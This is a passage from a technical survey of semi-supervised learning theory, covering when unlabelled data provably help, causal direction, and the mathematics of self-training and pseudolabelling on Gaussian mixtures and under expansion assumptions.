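Castelli and Cover's classic 1995 analysis applies to data from a mixture of two distributions, one for each class. It assumes unlimited unlabelled data and an *identifiable* mixture, meaning that p(x) can be split into its class distributions in only one way, as is true of Gaussian mixtures. The learner can then work out both distributions from p(x), and its error rate approaches that of the Bayes classifier exponentially fast as the number of labelled examples grows.

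In 1996 they treated a learner that knows the two class densities, p₁ and p₂, but not which label belongs to which or how common each class is. Sinha and Belkin (2007), in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, state the result for l labelled and u unlabelled examples. Apart from lower-order terms, the excess over the Bayes classifier's error rate is

(a term of order 1/u) + e^(−Dl)

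D = −ln[ 2√(a(1 − a)) × ∫ √(p₁(x) p₂(x)) dx ]

where a is the share of the first class. The integral measures how much the classes overlap. For two equally common Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1 and means m apart, D works out at m²/8. If the means are four standard deviations apart, D is 2, and each additional label divides the second term by about seven. At two standard deviations, each label divides it by only 1.6.

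This requires a lot of unlabelled data. When the learner also has to estimate the centres of the Gaussians, a bound by Ratsaby and Venkatesh has a term inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of unlabelled inputs, so halving that term takes eight times as many.

Rigollet obtained an exponential rate without assuming any particular shape for the clusters. The method estimates the dense regions from unlabelled inputs, merges pieces that nearly touch, and labels each remaining piece by majority vote. For each cluster, multiply its share of the data by the average lead of the more probable label over the other, and let δ be the smallest nonzero product. If the learner knows the density exactly and has n labels, the excess error inside the clusters is at most

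2e^(−nδ²/2)

If two clusters each hold half the data and the labels in each split 70 to 30, the lead is 0.4 and δ is 0.2. The bound is 0.5% with 300 labels and about 0.001% with 600. Estimating the density adds a term that shrinks more slowly, as a power of the number of unlabelled inputs. Unlabelled data do not improve the rate outside the clusters. So if a fixed share of inputs lies there, those inputs eventually account for most of the excess error.

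A learner with only labelled examples can also discover clusters, because those examples have inputs too. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, compare the width of the gap between clusters with the typical spacing of the examples. In d dimensions, n examples in a unit cube are about n^(−1/d) apart. In a unit square, 100 labelled examples are about 0.1 apart and a million unlabelled ones about 0.001. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, unlabelled data help when the gap is between 0.001 and 0.1 wide, because the labelled examples alone are enough to detect a wider gap and even the unlabelled ones are too sparse to detect a narrower one. Unlabelled data can also help when clusters overlap, if the overlap is wide enough for the jump in density at its edges to be detectable.

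This explains some apparently conflicting results. For any fixed gap, a learner that keeps receiving labels can eventually detect the gap from the labelled data alone, so unlabelled data do not improve its rate of learning in the long run. When labels are limited, unlabelled data can help a great deal, but the guarantees of Singh and colleagues require very large amounts of them. For predicting numerical quantities from n labels in d dimensions, they assume many more than n^(2d) unlabelled inputs, which for 100 labels in two dimensions means well over 100 million. For an exponential gain in classification, the number of unlabelled inputs must grow exponentially with the number of labels.

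### The worst case

These results all assume that labels follow clusters. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, asked what remains without that assumption, and gave the semi-supervised learner perfect knowledge of p(x). In their simplest task, inputs lie on a line and every input up to some unknown threshold is positive. A supervised learner can place its threshold at the last positive example. To have an error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs at most

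ln(1/δ)/ε labels

A learner that knows p(x) can instead choose the point that halves the probability between the last positive and the first negative example. It needs about half as many labels when δ is very small, and no method can do much better. For an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the guarantees require 300 labels without knowledge of p(x) and 185 with it.

Even widely separated clusters would not reduce the number of labels needed any further. Ben-David and colleagues compare the line to a strip of rubber that can be stretched to turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one. A threshold remains a threshold after stretching, so the task is equally hard for all smooth distributions. This holds for the worst case, in which the true threshold may cut through a cluster.

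They conjectured that for every hypothesis class, knowing p(x) reduces the number of labels needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor. Mey and Loog report that the answer depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. Darnstädt and colleagues proved a bound in 2013 for classes that have finite dimension and contain a perfectly correct function. If the supervised learner is allowed twice the error rate, the reduction is at most a factor roughly proportional to the dimension, apart from a logarithmic factor. Golovnev and colleagues showed in 2019 that reductions of that size do occur. Since the dimension can be arbitrarily large, a "constant factor" may still be a substantial reduction.

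The conjecture is false for infinite VC dimension. In Darnstädt and colleagues' counterexample, inputs are strings of bits, and the label is either the bit at one fixed position or always 0. Nearly all positions almost always hold a 0, but the exceptions differ from one distribution to another. Unlabelled strings reveal the exceptions, and the learner can ignore the other positions because, if the label is one of those bits, always answering 0 is accurate enough. No fixed number of labels is enough for a learner without unlabelled data to succeed on all these distributions.

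When the class need not contain a correct function, Globerson and colleagues found a counterexample in 2017 that also uses an infinite dimension. In 2019, Göpfert and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for finite dimension, under a mild condition on p(x) and with no restriction on how labels are assigned. A counterpart to Darnstädt and colleagues' bound was still an open problem when Mey and Loog revised their survey in 2020.

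Ben-David and colleagues also argue that under Rigollet's cluster assumption, knowing p(x) reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of d, the number of input dimensions. This bound is compatible with Rigollet's exponential rate because its worst case includes clusters whose labels split almost evenly, where many labels are needed to identify the majority class, while Rigollet treats the majority's lead as fixed. For an image with hundreds of pixels, a factor of d would still be a large saving.

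### When the assumption is wrong

Classes can form well-behaved groups and still violate low-density separation. Ben-David and colleagues describe two equally common Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1 and means at 0 and 2. The best boundary is at 1, which is the densest point of the combined data, so any move towards sparser inputs increases the error. In a second example, one class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The best boundary is near 1.7 and has an error rate of about 8.5%, while a boundary at the sparsest point between the classes, near 2.4, has an error rate of about 11%. In a third example, a boundary at the sparsest point has twice the error rate of the best boundary.

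The loss can be much greater if the clusters reflect something other than the label. Suppose a collection of reviews is half English and half French, half of the reviews in each language are favourable, and the task is to identify the favourable ones. The most obvious clusters are the two languages. A student that gives each cluster one label has an accuracy of 50%, even if its teacher was right on 80% of the reviews. More unlabelled reviews would help the student separate the languages but would not improve its accuracy.

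Sinha and Belkin studied a milder case, in which a mixture model fits the data approximately. Their learner uses unlabelled data to fit the model and labels to assign classes to its two regions. The excess error falls exponentially with the number of labels, l, until it is about as large as the mismatch between the model and the true class distributions. To reduce the error further, the learner has to abandon the model and estimate the boundary from labels, and the excess then falls only as 1/√l. Past a certain point, more unlabelled data do not help because they only determine the best-fitting wrong model more precisely.

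No general safeguard can rule out that using unlabelled data will make a classifier worse. According to Mey and Loog, Krijthe and Loog proved in 2018 that for a broad family of margin-based classifiers, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled inputs on which the semi-supervised classifier does worse than the supervised one. A developer therefore needs either a reason to expect the labels to follow the clusters or enough true labels to check.

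### Whether the label causes the input

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) propose that causal knowledge can supply such a reason. They assume that the process that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how the causes are distributed. For instance, cells splice genetic sequences by much the same mechanism whichever sequences they contain. If the input causes the label, as when a program predicts splicing from a sequence, then p(x) is the distribution of the cause and p(y|x) is the mechanism. By assumption, p(x) then contains no information about p(y|x), which is Seeger's situation, so unlabelled inputs cannot improve the estimate of p(y|x).

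In *anticausal* learning, the label causes the input. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The independent parts here are p(y), how often people write each digit, and p(x|y), how they write it. Both p(x) and p(y|x) depend on these two parts, so information about p(x) can also be information about p(y|x). The cluster assumption is plausible for handwriting because each digit contributes its own group of images to p(x). *Towards Causal Representation Learning (2021)* makes a similar connection with co-training. Two views are independent given the label, as Blum and Mitchell's theorem requires, if the label is their only common cause.

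The argument rests on an assumption about nature, so it needs testing. Schölkopf and colleagues reviewed published results on predicting numerical quantities and found that unlabelled inputs had improved predictions on all seven anticausal data sets but usually made little difference on nine causal ones.

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin et al., 2021) compiles published results for language tasks, including some from self-training and co-training. The average gain from unlabelled data was 0.04 points in 55 causal cases and 1.70 points in 50 anticausal ones. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.011), but individual results varied widely. The standard deviation in the causal group was 4.23 points, so some causal cases must have gained or lost several points.

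They also ran an experiment in which they controlled the causal direction. They encrypted English sentences by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, then corrupted either the cipher or the English text, which made the corrupted text the effect. Unlabelled data raised the score for predicting the effect from the cause by 2 to 4 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct text, and the score for recovering the cause from the effect by 38 points. The larger gain for recovering the cause fits the theory, but the method may explain part of its size. The extra training on unlabelled text consisted of removing noise, which only the anticausal task required. That task also started from a lower score, about 8 points against 17 to 19, so it had more room to improve.

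Many real inputs include both causes and effects of the label. A patient's record may list smoking, which can cause a disease, and a cough, which the disease can cause. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (von Kügelgen et al., 2019) shows that the useful information in unlabelled records is then the distribution of the effects given the causes. In this example, that is how coughs vary among patients with the same smoking history. Knowing how many patients smoke would not help to diagnose them.

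## Repeated pseudolabelling on two overlapping clusters, step by step

When labels follow clusters of a simple shape, a short calculation gives the exact effect of each round of pseudolabelling. Suppose that the true label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and that each input is

x = yμ + z

where μ is a vector and z is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 in every direction. The inputs then form two overlapping clusters with centres at μ and −μ. The Bayes classifier predicts the sign of μ·x. The teacher predicts the sign of β·x, where β is a vector of length 1 at an angle θ to μ.

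Let a = μ·β, which equals the length of μ times cos θ. The score β·x of a positive example is Gaussian with mean a and variance 1, so the teacher's error rate is Φ(−a), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The error rate depends only on θ and is lowest when β points in the same direction as μ.

### One round with unlimited data

A simple student multiplies each input by its pseudolabel and uses the average as its new direction. With true labels, this average would be exactly μ. To find the average with pseudolabels, we can split each input into a part along β and a part perpendicular to β.

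The pseudolabel depends only on the part along β. The noise in the perpendicular part is independent of it and averages to zero. What remains there is the perpendicular part of μ, multiplied by the teacher's probability of being right minus its probability of being wrong, which is 2Φ(a) − 1. Along β, the pseudolabel always has the same sign as the score, so their product is the size of the score, which averages a(2Φ(a) − 1) + 2φ(a), where φ is the normal density. Adding the two parts gives

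new direction = (2Φ(a) − 1)μ + 2φ(a)β

If the teacher is better than chance, a is positive and so are both coefficients. The new direction therefore lies between β and μ. Take a μ of length 2 and a teacher at 60°:

| | Angle to μ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60° | 15.9% |
| After one round | 14.6° | 2.6% |
| After two rounds | 0.9° | 2.3% |
| Bayes classifier | 0° | 2.3% |

The first student disagrees with its teacher on about 14.3% of inputs. It repairs 13.8% and spoils only 0.5%.

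The student improves on the teacher by using the part of the input perpendicular to β, which the teacher does not use. In that part, the teacher's mistakes behave like random label noise, and 2Φ(a) − 1 is the factor 1 − 2η from Angluin and Laird's analysis. The parts along β and perpendicular to it are in effect the two views of co-training, because they are independent given the label when each Gaussian cluster has equal variance in every direction. In the example, μ has a length of 1 along β and 1.73 perpendicular to it, while the student's average has lengths of 1.17 and 1.18. The student therefore still gives the perpendicular part too little weight, but enough to remove most of the teacher's errors.

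### The same pseudolabels, different students

With unlimited data, a linear student that minimised disagreement with these pseudolabels would copy its teacher. The averaging student improves because it does not fit its labels as closely as it could. A student trained by least squares, which brings w·x as close as possible to the pseudolabel of +1 or −1, improves too, but by less. The same calculation puts it at 52.5° after one round, with an error rate of 11.2%.

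Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, prove that least squares can fail to improve on its teacher. In their example, the points in each class lie at varying distances along μ, so that the two classes together form a single Gaussian with no gap between them. Least squares then returns a multiple of β, so every prediction stays the same. If the distances have a lower limit, which leaves a gap between the classes before noise is added, least squares improves on a good enough teacher.

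Even without a gap, penalising large weights restores the improvement. So does stopping after a single training step, which amounts to averaging. With a single step, each round multiplies the cotangent of the angle to μ by 1 + 1/σ², where σ² is the noise variance and the signal along μ has a mean square of 1. This factor is the ratio of the data's variance along μ to its variance in any other direction. The loop is then equivalent to power iteration, a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most. It reaches the right answer because that direction also determines the label.

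### When unlabelled data are limited

With finite data, the noise does not average out completely. Oymak and Gulcu derive the resulting angle exactly for the limit of many dimensions, where it depends on the number of unlabelled inputs per dimension. For the teacher at 60° and inputs with 1,000 dimensions, their formula gives these error rates:

| New unlabelled inputs in each round | After one round | After many rounds |
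|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.4% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Unlimited | 2.6% | 2.3% |

The loop settles at a *fixed point*, where the improvement from each round offsets the new sampling noise. With 1,000 inputs per round, the error at that point is still well above the Bayes error rate. The first student is worse than its teacher if there are fewer than about 130 inputs per round.

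Rejecting low-confidence inputs can help when data is limited. In the example, dropping every input with a score between −0.5 and 0.5 discards 24% of them and reduces the error rate of the remaining pseudolabels from 15.9% to 8.8%. With 1,000 inputs, the student's error rate after one round falls from 4.9% to 4.7%, and the number of inputs needed to improve on the teacher falls from about 130 to 117. But with unlimited data, rejection raises the student's error rate slightly, from 2.6% to 2.7%, because the remaining inputs lie further out along β and pull the average towards the teacher's own direction.

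These results assume a new batch of inputs in every round. In simulations with 400 dimensions and 20 true labels, Oymak and Gulcu found that three rounds on new batches could do noticeably better than 20 rounds on a single batch. Part of the advantage may come from the larger total number of inputs, but Oymak and Gulcu also point to confirmation bias, in which a classifier that relabels the same inputs can keep repeating its earlier mistakes.

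The averaging loop is also a form of *k-means*, which finds clusters without labels by repeatedly assigning each point to its nearest centre and recomputing the centres. In *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians Using the k-Means Algorithm*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and Vattani (2009) show that the loop can reach μ or −μ even from a random starting direction, in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions, d. When μ is longer than 1, each round needs roughly d/‖μ‖² inputs, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can estimate μ well from far fewer.

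A weak teacher can therefore be enough here. A teacher at 85° is wrong 43% of the time, but with unlimited data the next two classifiers have error rates of 21% and 3.1%. The teacher mainly determines which label each cluster gets. If it starts at more than 90°, the loop converges to −μ, which has an error rate of 97.7%.

### A guarantee for gradient training

Practical self-training usually updates a classifier by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce a loss. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee for this procedure that also covers clusters of other shapes. Each step labels a new batch of inputs with the current classifier, takes one gradient step on those pseudolabels, and rescales the classifier's weights to length 1 so that training can't lower the loss merely by enlarging them.

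If the teacher's error rate is below a certain constant, this procedure produces, with high probability, a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the Bayes error rate. It needs about d/ε² unlabelled inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof uses every assumption about the data to show that, apart from sampling error, each step moves the classifier towards μ by an amount at least proportional to sin²θ, so progress continues until the angle θ is small.

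| Assumption | Role |
|---|---|
| The classes are equally common and have the same shape | The best boundary passes through the midpoint between the centres, so the student only has to learn a direction |
| The noise is the same in every direction | Noise perpendicular to β averages out |
| The density falls with distance from a cluster's centre | The nearer centre is the more probable one, so the Bayes classifier is the sign of μ·x |
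| Very distant inputs are rare | A few extreme inputs cannot dominate a step |
| Enough noise vectors are short | Enough inputs have moderate scores, where the loss still has a slope, so each step makes progress |
| The density is nowhere too high along any direction | A small remaining angle causes only a small excess error |

The constant is

R² / (72 C U′)

Here 1/U′ is the lowest density of the noise within a distance R of its centre, in any two-dimensional projection. C is 1 for the exponential loss and 2 for the logistic loss. For Gaussian clusters, the limit on the teacher's error is at most about 0.16%, so the theorem does not cover the worked example, where even the Bayes classifier is wrong 2.3% of the time. The theorem is useful for showing how the amount of data needed scales, rather than how accurate the teacher must be, since the calculation with unlimited data indicates that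 much weaker teachers can succeed.

Frei and colleagues also prove that a number of true labels proportional to d is enough to train a suitable teacher, however small ε is. Their proof assumes each centre is more than 60 standard deviations from the midpoint. They do not present self-training as the best method for such data, and specialised clustering methods need only about d/ε unlabelled inputs when the clusters are Gaussian.

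### A few large updates or many small ones

Takahashi (2022) predicts in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* that the best kind of pseudolabel depends on the number of rounds. In the paper's setup, the student trains to completion in every round, with a penalty on large weights, and the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. Takahashi calls the results predictions because the analysis uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a full mathematical justification. The predictions agreed well with simulations in 8,192 dimensions.

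With only a few rounds, the best strategy is the intuitive one of keeping the confident pseudolabels, treating them as nearly certain, and changing the classifier a lot each time. With many rounds, *soft labels* work better. These are the teacher's predicted probabilities, such as 0.7, used in place of a definite class. Without a penalty on the weights, a student trained on soft labels would reproduce its teacher exactly. With a small penalty λ, each round moves the student towards μ by an amount proportional to λ and adds noise with variance proportional to λ². Over 1/λ rounds, the progress adds up to a fixed amount, while the noise variance adds up to only about λ. When the clusters are equally large, the final classifier is almost as accurate as one trained on the same number of inputs with true labels.

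Each batch must be large enough for this to work. With a squared loss, it needs more inputs than dimensions. Soft labels may matter less in related procedures. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) examines a model that learns from noisy labels and then retrains on its own predictions. It finds that soft and hard labels often give similar gains, and that too many stages of retraining reduced the model's accuracy.

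### Unequal clusters

If one cluster is larger than the other, the average of inputs times pseudolabels stays the same, as long as the teacher's boundary passes through the midpoint. But the best boundary moves from the midpoint towards the smaller cluster, by about 0.35 standard deviations in the worked example when the clusters hold 80% and 20% of the data. The student therefore also has to learn an intercept, a constant that it adds to every score.

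Takahashi shows that repeated training can upset the balance between the weights and the intercept, because the penalty shrinks the weights a little in every round but does not directly affect the intercept. Eventually the intercept can outweigh the rest of the score, and the classifier gives nearly every input the same label even though its direction is almost perfect. In the calculations, ordinary self-training was measurably worse than training on true labels even with a split of 49.5% to 50.5%.

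Takahashi proposes keeping the intercept of the initial classifier and gradually changing the pseudolabels from soft to hard, which counteracts the shrinking of the weights. Together, these remedies brought the error rate close to that of training on true labels, even when one cluster held only 20% of the data. Fixing the intercept depends on having enough true labels to estimate it well at the start.

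### When the largest clusters are not the classes

The loop can also move away from the label if the data have a stronger cluster structure in another direction. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that with several Gaussian clusters, the averaging procedure converges to some direction within the space that contains all the centres, but this direction need not separate the classes.

For example, suppose that in the collection of English and French reviews described earlier, μ has length 2 and separates favourable from unfavourable reviews, while a perpendicular vector of length 4 separates the languages. All four combinations of sentiment and language are equally common. If the teacher's direction is 20° from μ and leans towards the language direction, the teacher's error rate is 15.3%, slightly lower than that of the teacher at 60° in the original example.

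| | Angle to μ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 20° | 15.3% |
| After one round | 38° | 40.5% |
| After two rounds | 80° | 50.0% |

The teacher's errors depend on the language, so its pseudolabels match the language 65% of the time and the true label 85% of the time. The weaker match still has a large effect because the languages are twice as far apart as the classes. In the average, language contributes a length of 1.2 and the true label 1.4, and the next round increases language's share. For a teacher that errs only towards the language direction, the loop helps only if the starting angle is below about 5.5°, or an error rate of about 3.1%. The accuracy a teacher needs therefore depends on what else varies in the data.

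### When self-training drops a spurious feature

A *spurious feature* is correlated with the label in the labelled data but not in the data where the classifier will be used. For example, hair colour might correlate with gender in a badly chosen set of photographs. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies a teacher that has learned such a feature and then trains on its own pseudolabels for unlabelled data in which the feature is unrelated to the label. In the paper's theory, the spurious feature is Gaussian, so it forms no clusters of its own, unlike language in the previous example.

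The loss on an unlabelled input with score t is e^(−|t|), which behaves much like the entropy penalty described earlier. Let m be the part of the score that comes from genuine features. The spurious feature adds random variation to m, and its effect on the average loss depends on how far m is from zero:

| Genuine part of the score | Loss without the spurious feature | Average loss when it adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 |
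|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

For a confident input, variation in the spurious feature raises the average loss, because moving towards the boundary increases the loss more than moving away reduces it. Training on these inputs therefore reduces the feature's weight. For an input with no genuine signal, any variation moves the score away from the boundary and lowers the loss, so training increases the weight. In this comparison, one input without signal outweighs about 15 confident ones.

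Chen and colleagues prove that the weight of the spurious feature shrinks to zero under two conditions. The genuine features must form well-separated clusters, each with a single peak that is neither too wide nor too narrow. The teacher must also be reasonably accurate on the unlabelled data and not rely too heavily on the spurious feature. High accuracy alone is not enough, because a small group of inputs near the boundary can still increase the spurious weight if most inputs have extremely large scores. The loss is almost flat at those scores, so those inputs contribute very little to the gradient.

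Their experiments with neural networks show both outcomes. In one, gender matched hair colour perfectly in the labelled photographs but not in the unlabelled ones. Self-training raised accuracy from 81% to 88%, and most of the predictions it corrected had been wrong because of hair colour. In a two-class task with coloured handwritten digits, it corrected 349 of 10,000 test predictions and made 86 correct ones wrong.

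With ten digit classes, whether self-training helped depended on how strongly colour correlated with the digit in the labelled images. When colour matched the digit in 95% of them, the teacher was right on 82% of images without that correlation, and self-training raised accuracy to 91%. When colour matched in 97%, the teacher was right on 72%, and self-training lowered accuracy to 67%.

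## How correctly labelled neighbours correct wrong labels

The calculations for Gaussian clusters depend on the clusters' shape, and classes of photographs or web pages rarely have such a simple shape. *Expansion* is a condition on how well a class is connected, whatever its shape. It requires, roughly, that every small group of examples has neighbours in the rest of its class. Correct labels can then spread from example to example, and where a teacher mislabels a small group, the group's correctly labelled neighbours outnumber it.

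### Expansion between two views

Expansion entered the theory of self-training through co-training. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004) showed in *Co-Training and Expansion* that expansion can replace Blum and Mitchell's much stronger assumption of independent views if the two classifiers exchange labels over many rounds.

Their definition covers only the truly positive examples. Let S₁ be a set of values of the first view on which a classifier is confident that the label is positive, and let S₂ be such a set for the second view. The distribution is *ε-expanding* if every pair of sets satisfies

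Pr(exactly one classifier is confident) ≥ ε × min[Pr(both are), Pr(neither is)]

Suppose that both classifiers are confident on 10% of positive examples, neither is on 85%, and exactly one is on 5%. This pair of sets meets the condition for any ε up to 0.5. One classifier can give the other new labels only on that 5%. If there were no such examples, co-training would stop with 85% of the positives still unlabelled.

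If the views are independent given the label, they satisfy a far stronger kind of expansion. Even a tiny confident set in one view occurs together with every kind of positive example in the other, so one round of training is enough. Balcan and colleagues give an example that needs more than one round. The positive examples form many clusters in each view, and each cluster in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other. A student that gives every cluster a single label can start from one labelled example, label its cluster, use that to label three clusters in the other view, and continue from there. This works if the clusters are well connected. If they fell into two groups with no links between them, labels from one group would never reach the other.

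The number of rounds needed is at most proportional to

(1/ε) × [ln(1/final error) + 1/(share of positives labelled at the start)]

The proof first shows that the share of positives on which both classifiers are confident grows by a constant factor per round. It then shows that, once this share is large, the remaining share shrinks by a constant factor in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε.

All of this requires that a confident classifier is never wrong. A learner that draws the smallest rectangle around the positive examples it has seen has this property if the true positive region is a rectangle, because it may miss some positives but never includes a negative. Without this guarantee, wrong labels spread along the same links as correct ones. Balcan and colleagues simulated this with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters in each view, and made 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the links join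 clusters of opposite classes. Accuracy rose as the positive label spread through the positive clusters, then fell as it spread through the negative ones.

### Neighbourhoods within one view

A trained teacher is sometimes confidently wrong, so a theory of self-training has to allow for errors in the pseudolabels. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) allows for them by using a version of expansion that needs only one view.

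They start from the changes to an input that should leave its label alone, such as cropping a photograph or shifting its colours slightly. The *transformation set* of x contains everything within a small distance r of some altered version of x:

B(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − T(x)‖ ≤ r for some permitted alteration T}

Two inputs are *neighbours* if their transformation sets overlap, so the neighbourhood of x is

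N(x) = {x′ : B(x) and B(x′) have a point in common}

For instance, two photographs of different dogs are neighbours if a crop of one nearly matches a crop of the other. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains the members of V and all their neighbours.

Let Pᵢ(V) be the share of class i that lies in V. The class satisfies *(a, c)-expansion* if every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a also satisfies

Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{c Pᵢ(V), 1}

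If a is 0.1 and c is 5, the neighbours of any 2% of the dog photographs must make up at least 10% of the dog photographs. This applies even if the 2% are all very similar pictures.

The *consistency loss* of a classifier G is the probability that at least one permitted change alters its answer:

R(G) = Pr(G(x′) ≠ G(x) for some x′ in B(x))

The theory also assumes *separation*, which means that the true labels have a consistency loss below a small number μ, so neighbours rarely belong to different classes. (This μ is a probability, unrelated to the vector μ that marked the centre of a Gaussian cluster.)

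### The guarantee

The student in this theory has to fit the pseudolabels and also give consistent answers. It minimises

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × (disagreement with the teacher) + 2c/(c − 1) × R(G) − (teacher's error rate)

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. Including it makes the whole expression an upper bound on the student's true error rate. Wei and colleagues prove that this bound holds for every classifier G, so a low value guarantees high accuracy even though the student's training uses no true labels.

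The proof requires the teacher to mislabel less than a third of each class. If ā is the largest share that it mislabels in any class, sets of up to that size must expand by a factor of more than 3. The number c is either that factor or 1/ā, whichever is smaller, because a set that holds 10% of a class can grow at most tenfold before it fills the class. Under these conditions, the best student satisfies

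student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (teacher's error) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

This follows from substituting the true labels into the objective. The true labels disagree with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, and their consistency loss is at most μ. The best student does at least as well on the objective as the true labels do, so its error can be no higher than the true labels' objective value.

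If the teacher's error rate is 10% and μ is 0.001, the bound is 5.25% at c = 5 and about 2.7% at c = 9. The c = 5 case also shows why copying the teacher is a poor strategy. A copy never disagrees with the teacher, but it has the same 10% error rate, so the bound can hold for it only if its consistency loss is at least 8%. Its score is then at least 2.5 × 8% − 10% = 10%, while the true labels score 5.25%.

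The cap on c makes the guarantee strongest for teachers that are already accurate. The table gives the lowest bound the theorem allows when the teacher is equally accurate on every class and μ is 0.001.

| Teacher's error | Largest possible c | Bound on student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.4% |
| 20% | 5 | 10.3% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 26.0% |

The guarantee may not apply if errors are concentrated in one class. With ten equally common classes, a teacher that mislabels 40% of one class and nothing else has an overall error rate of only 4%, but it violates the condition that less than a third of each class is mislabelled.

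### Why keeping an error costs more than correcting it

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the student is perfectly consistent and disagrees with the teacher exactly as often as the true labels do. Let M be the examples of one class that the teacher mislabels, and let V be the examples in M that the student also gets wrong.

Suppose M is 10% of the class, c is 5, and V is 4% of the class. The neighbourhood of V then covers at least 20% of the class. Only 10% of the class is mislabelled, so neighbours with correct pseudolabels make up at least 10% of the class. A consistent student gives those neighbours the same wrong label as V, so it disagrees with the teacher on them. It also disagrees with the teacher on the 6% of the class where it has corrected an error. In total, it disagrees with the teacher on at least 16% of the class, compared with 10% for the true labels, so this student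 cannot be the one described.

In general, correctly labelled neighbours of V make up at least cP(V) − P(M) of the class. When P(V) is larger than P(M)/(c − 1), this quantity exceeds P(V), and keeping the errors in V creates more disagreement than correcting them would. P(V) can therefore be at most P(M)/(c − 1), which is 2.5% in the example. The student may also spoil some labels that the teacher had right, but the limit on total disagreement keeps these to at most 2.5% as well. The two bounds together give the factor 2/(c − 1) in the theorem.

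The full proof extends the count to students that are inconsistent on some inputs, and penalises the inconsistency through R(G). It applies to the classifier with the lowest possible value of the objective, but ordinary training minimises a smoother loss and may stop at a worse solution.

### Neighbours that are missing from the training data

In a collection of photographs, crops of different pictures rarely match closely. Expansion can still hold, because it is a property of the whole distribution, which includes photographs that nobody has taken.

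Wei and colleagues illustrate this with Gaussian classes in d dimensions, where the only alterations allowed are small movements. Two inputs are neighbours if they are at most one standard deviation of a single coordinate apart. In 10,000 dimensions, two random members of a class are about 141 of these standard deviations apart, so a training set of any realistic size contains no neighbours. But the class still satisfies expansion with a = 0.5 and c = 1.5.

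For a Gaussian, the sets that expand least are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space with 10% of the class has its boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. If neighbours can be one standard deviation apart, the half-space and its neighbours together hold 39% of the class, 3.9 times as much. If neighbours can be three standard deviations apart, they hold 96%. These steps are small compared with the distance between two random points, which adds up over all 10,000 directions, but they are enough because leaving a half-space takes movement in only one direction.

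The class centres can also be close together. The separation condition holds if they are some multiple of √(ln d) standard deviations apart, and √(ln d) is about 3 in 10,000 dimensions. Members of the same class are then much further apart than the class centres are, so grouping the training points by distance would not recover the classes.

A second example extends this to curved shapes. Each class consists of the outputs, such as images, of a function applied to Gaussian variables. If the function stretches or shrinks distances by at most a factor of κ, a class has the same expansion as the Gaussian once r is κ times as large. The images may lie on a twisted surface that no straight boundary could separate from another class.

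Since the training set has no chain of neighbours along which labels could pass, the student has to carry them across the gaps. A network that is consistent around each training input may also be consistent around inputs that it has never seen. Wei and colleagues bound the risk that it is not, for n unlabelled inputs and any threshold t:

R(G) ≤ (share of training inputs with a robust margin of at most t) + (a measure of the network's size and weights)/(t√n) + smaller terms

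The *robust margin* is the smallest disturbance to the network's layers that changes the predicted label of at least one input in B(x). Doubling t or quadrupling n halves the second term. If some network separates the true classes with a large margin, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. It grows exponentially for methods that first map the dense regions, such as those of Rigollet and of Singh and colleagues. The bound omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the data requirement scales but not how many photographs are needed.

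### How strongly to alter the inputs

Stronger alterations enlarge every transformation set, so more inputs become neighbours and c rises. Wei and colleagues suggest this is one reason heavy cropping and recolouring improve methods that learn from unlabelled images. But some altered inputs may look like members of another class, which raises μ. If the teacher is wrong 10% of the time, increasing c from 5 to 9 is worthwhile as long as μ rises from 0.1% to no more than about 1.2%.

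Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, measured this trade-off in contrastive learning, a related method that trains a network to give altered versions of the same image similar features and different images different ones. They varied how much of each CIFAR-10 image the random crops kept, and counted two images as neighbours if a pretrained network gave some of their crops nearly the same features. When crops kept at least 99% of the image, most images had no neighbours, and a linear classifier on the learned features was right 25% of the time. Crops that kept between 8% and 100% raised its accuracy to 75%, and 96.4% of neighbouring pairs then belonged to the same class. With crops that kept only 1% to 3%, 87.6% of neighbouring pairs belonged to different classes and accuracy fell to 29%.

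### A check on generated images

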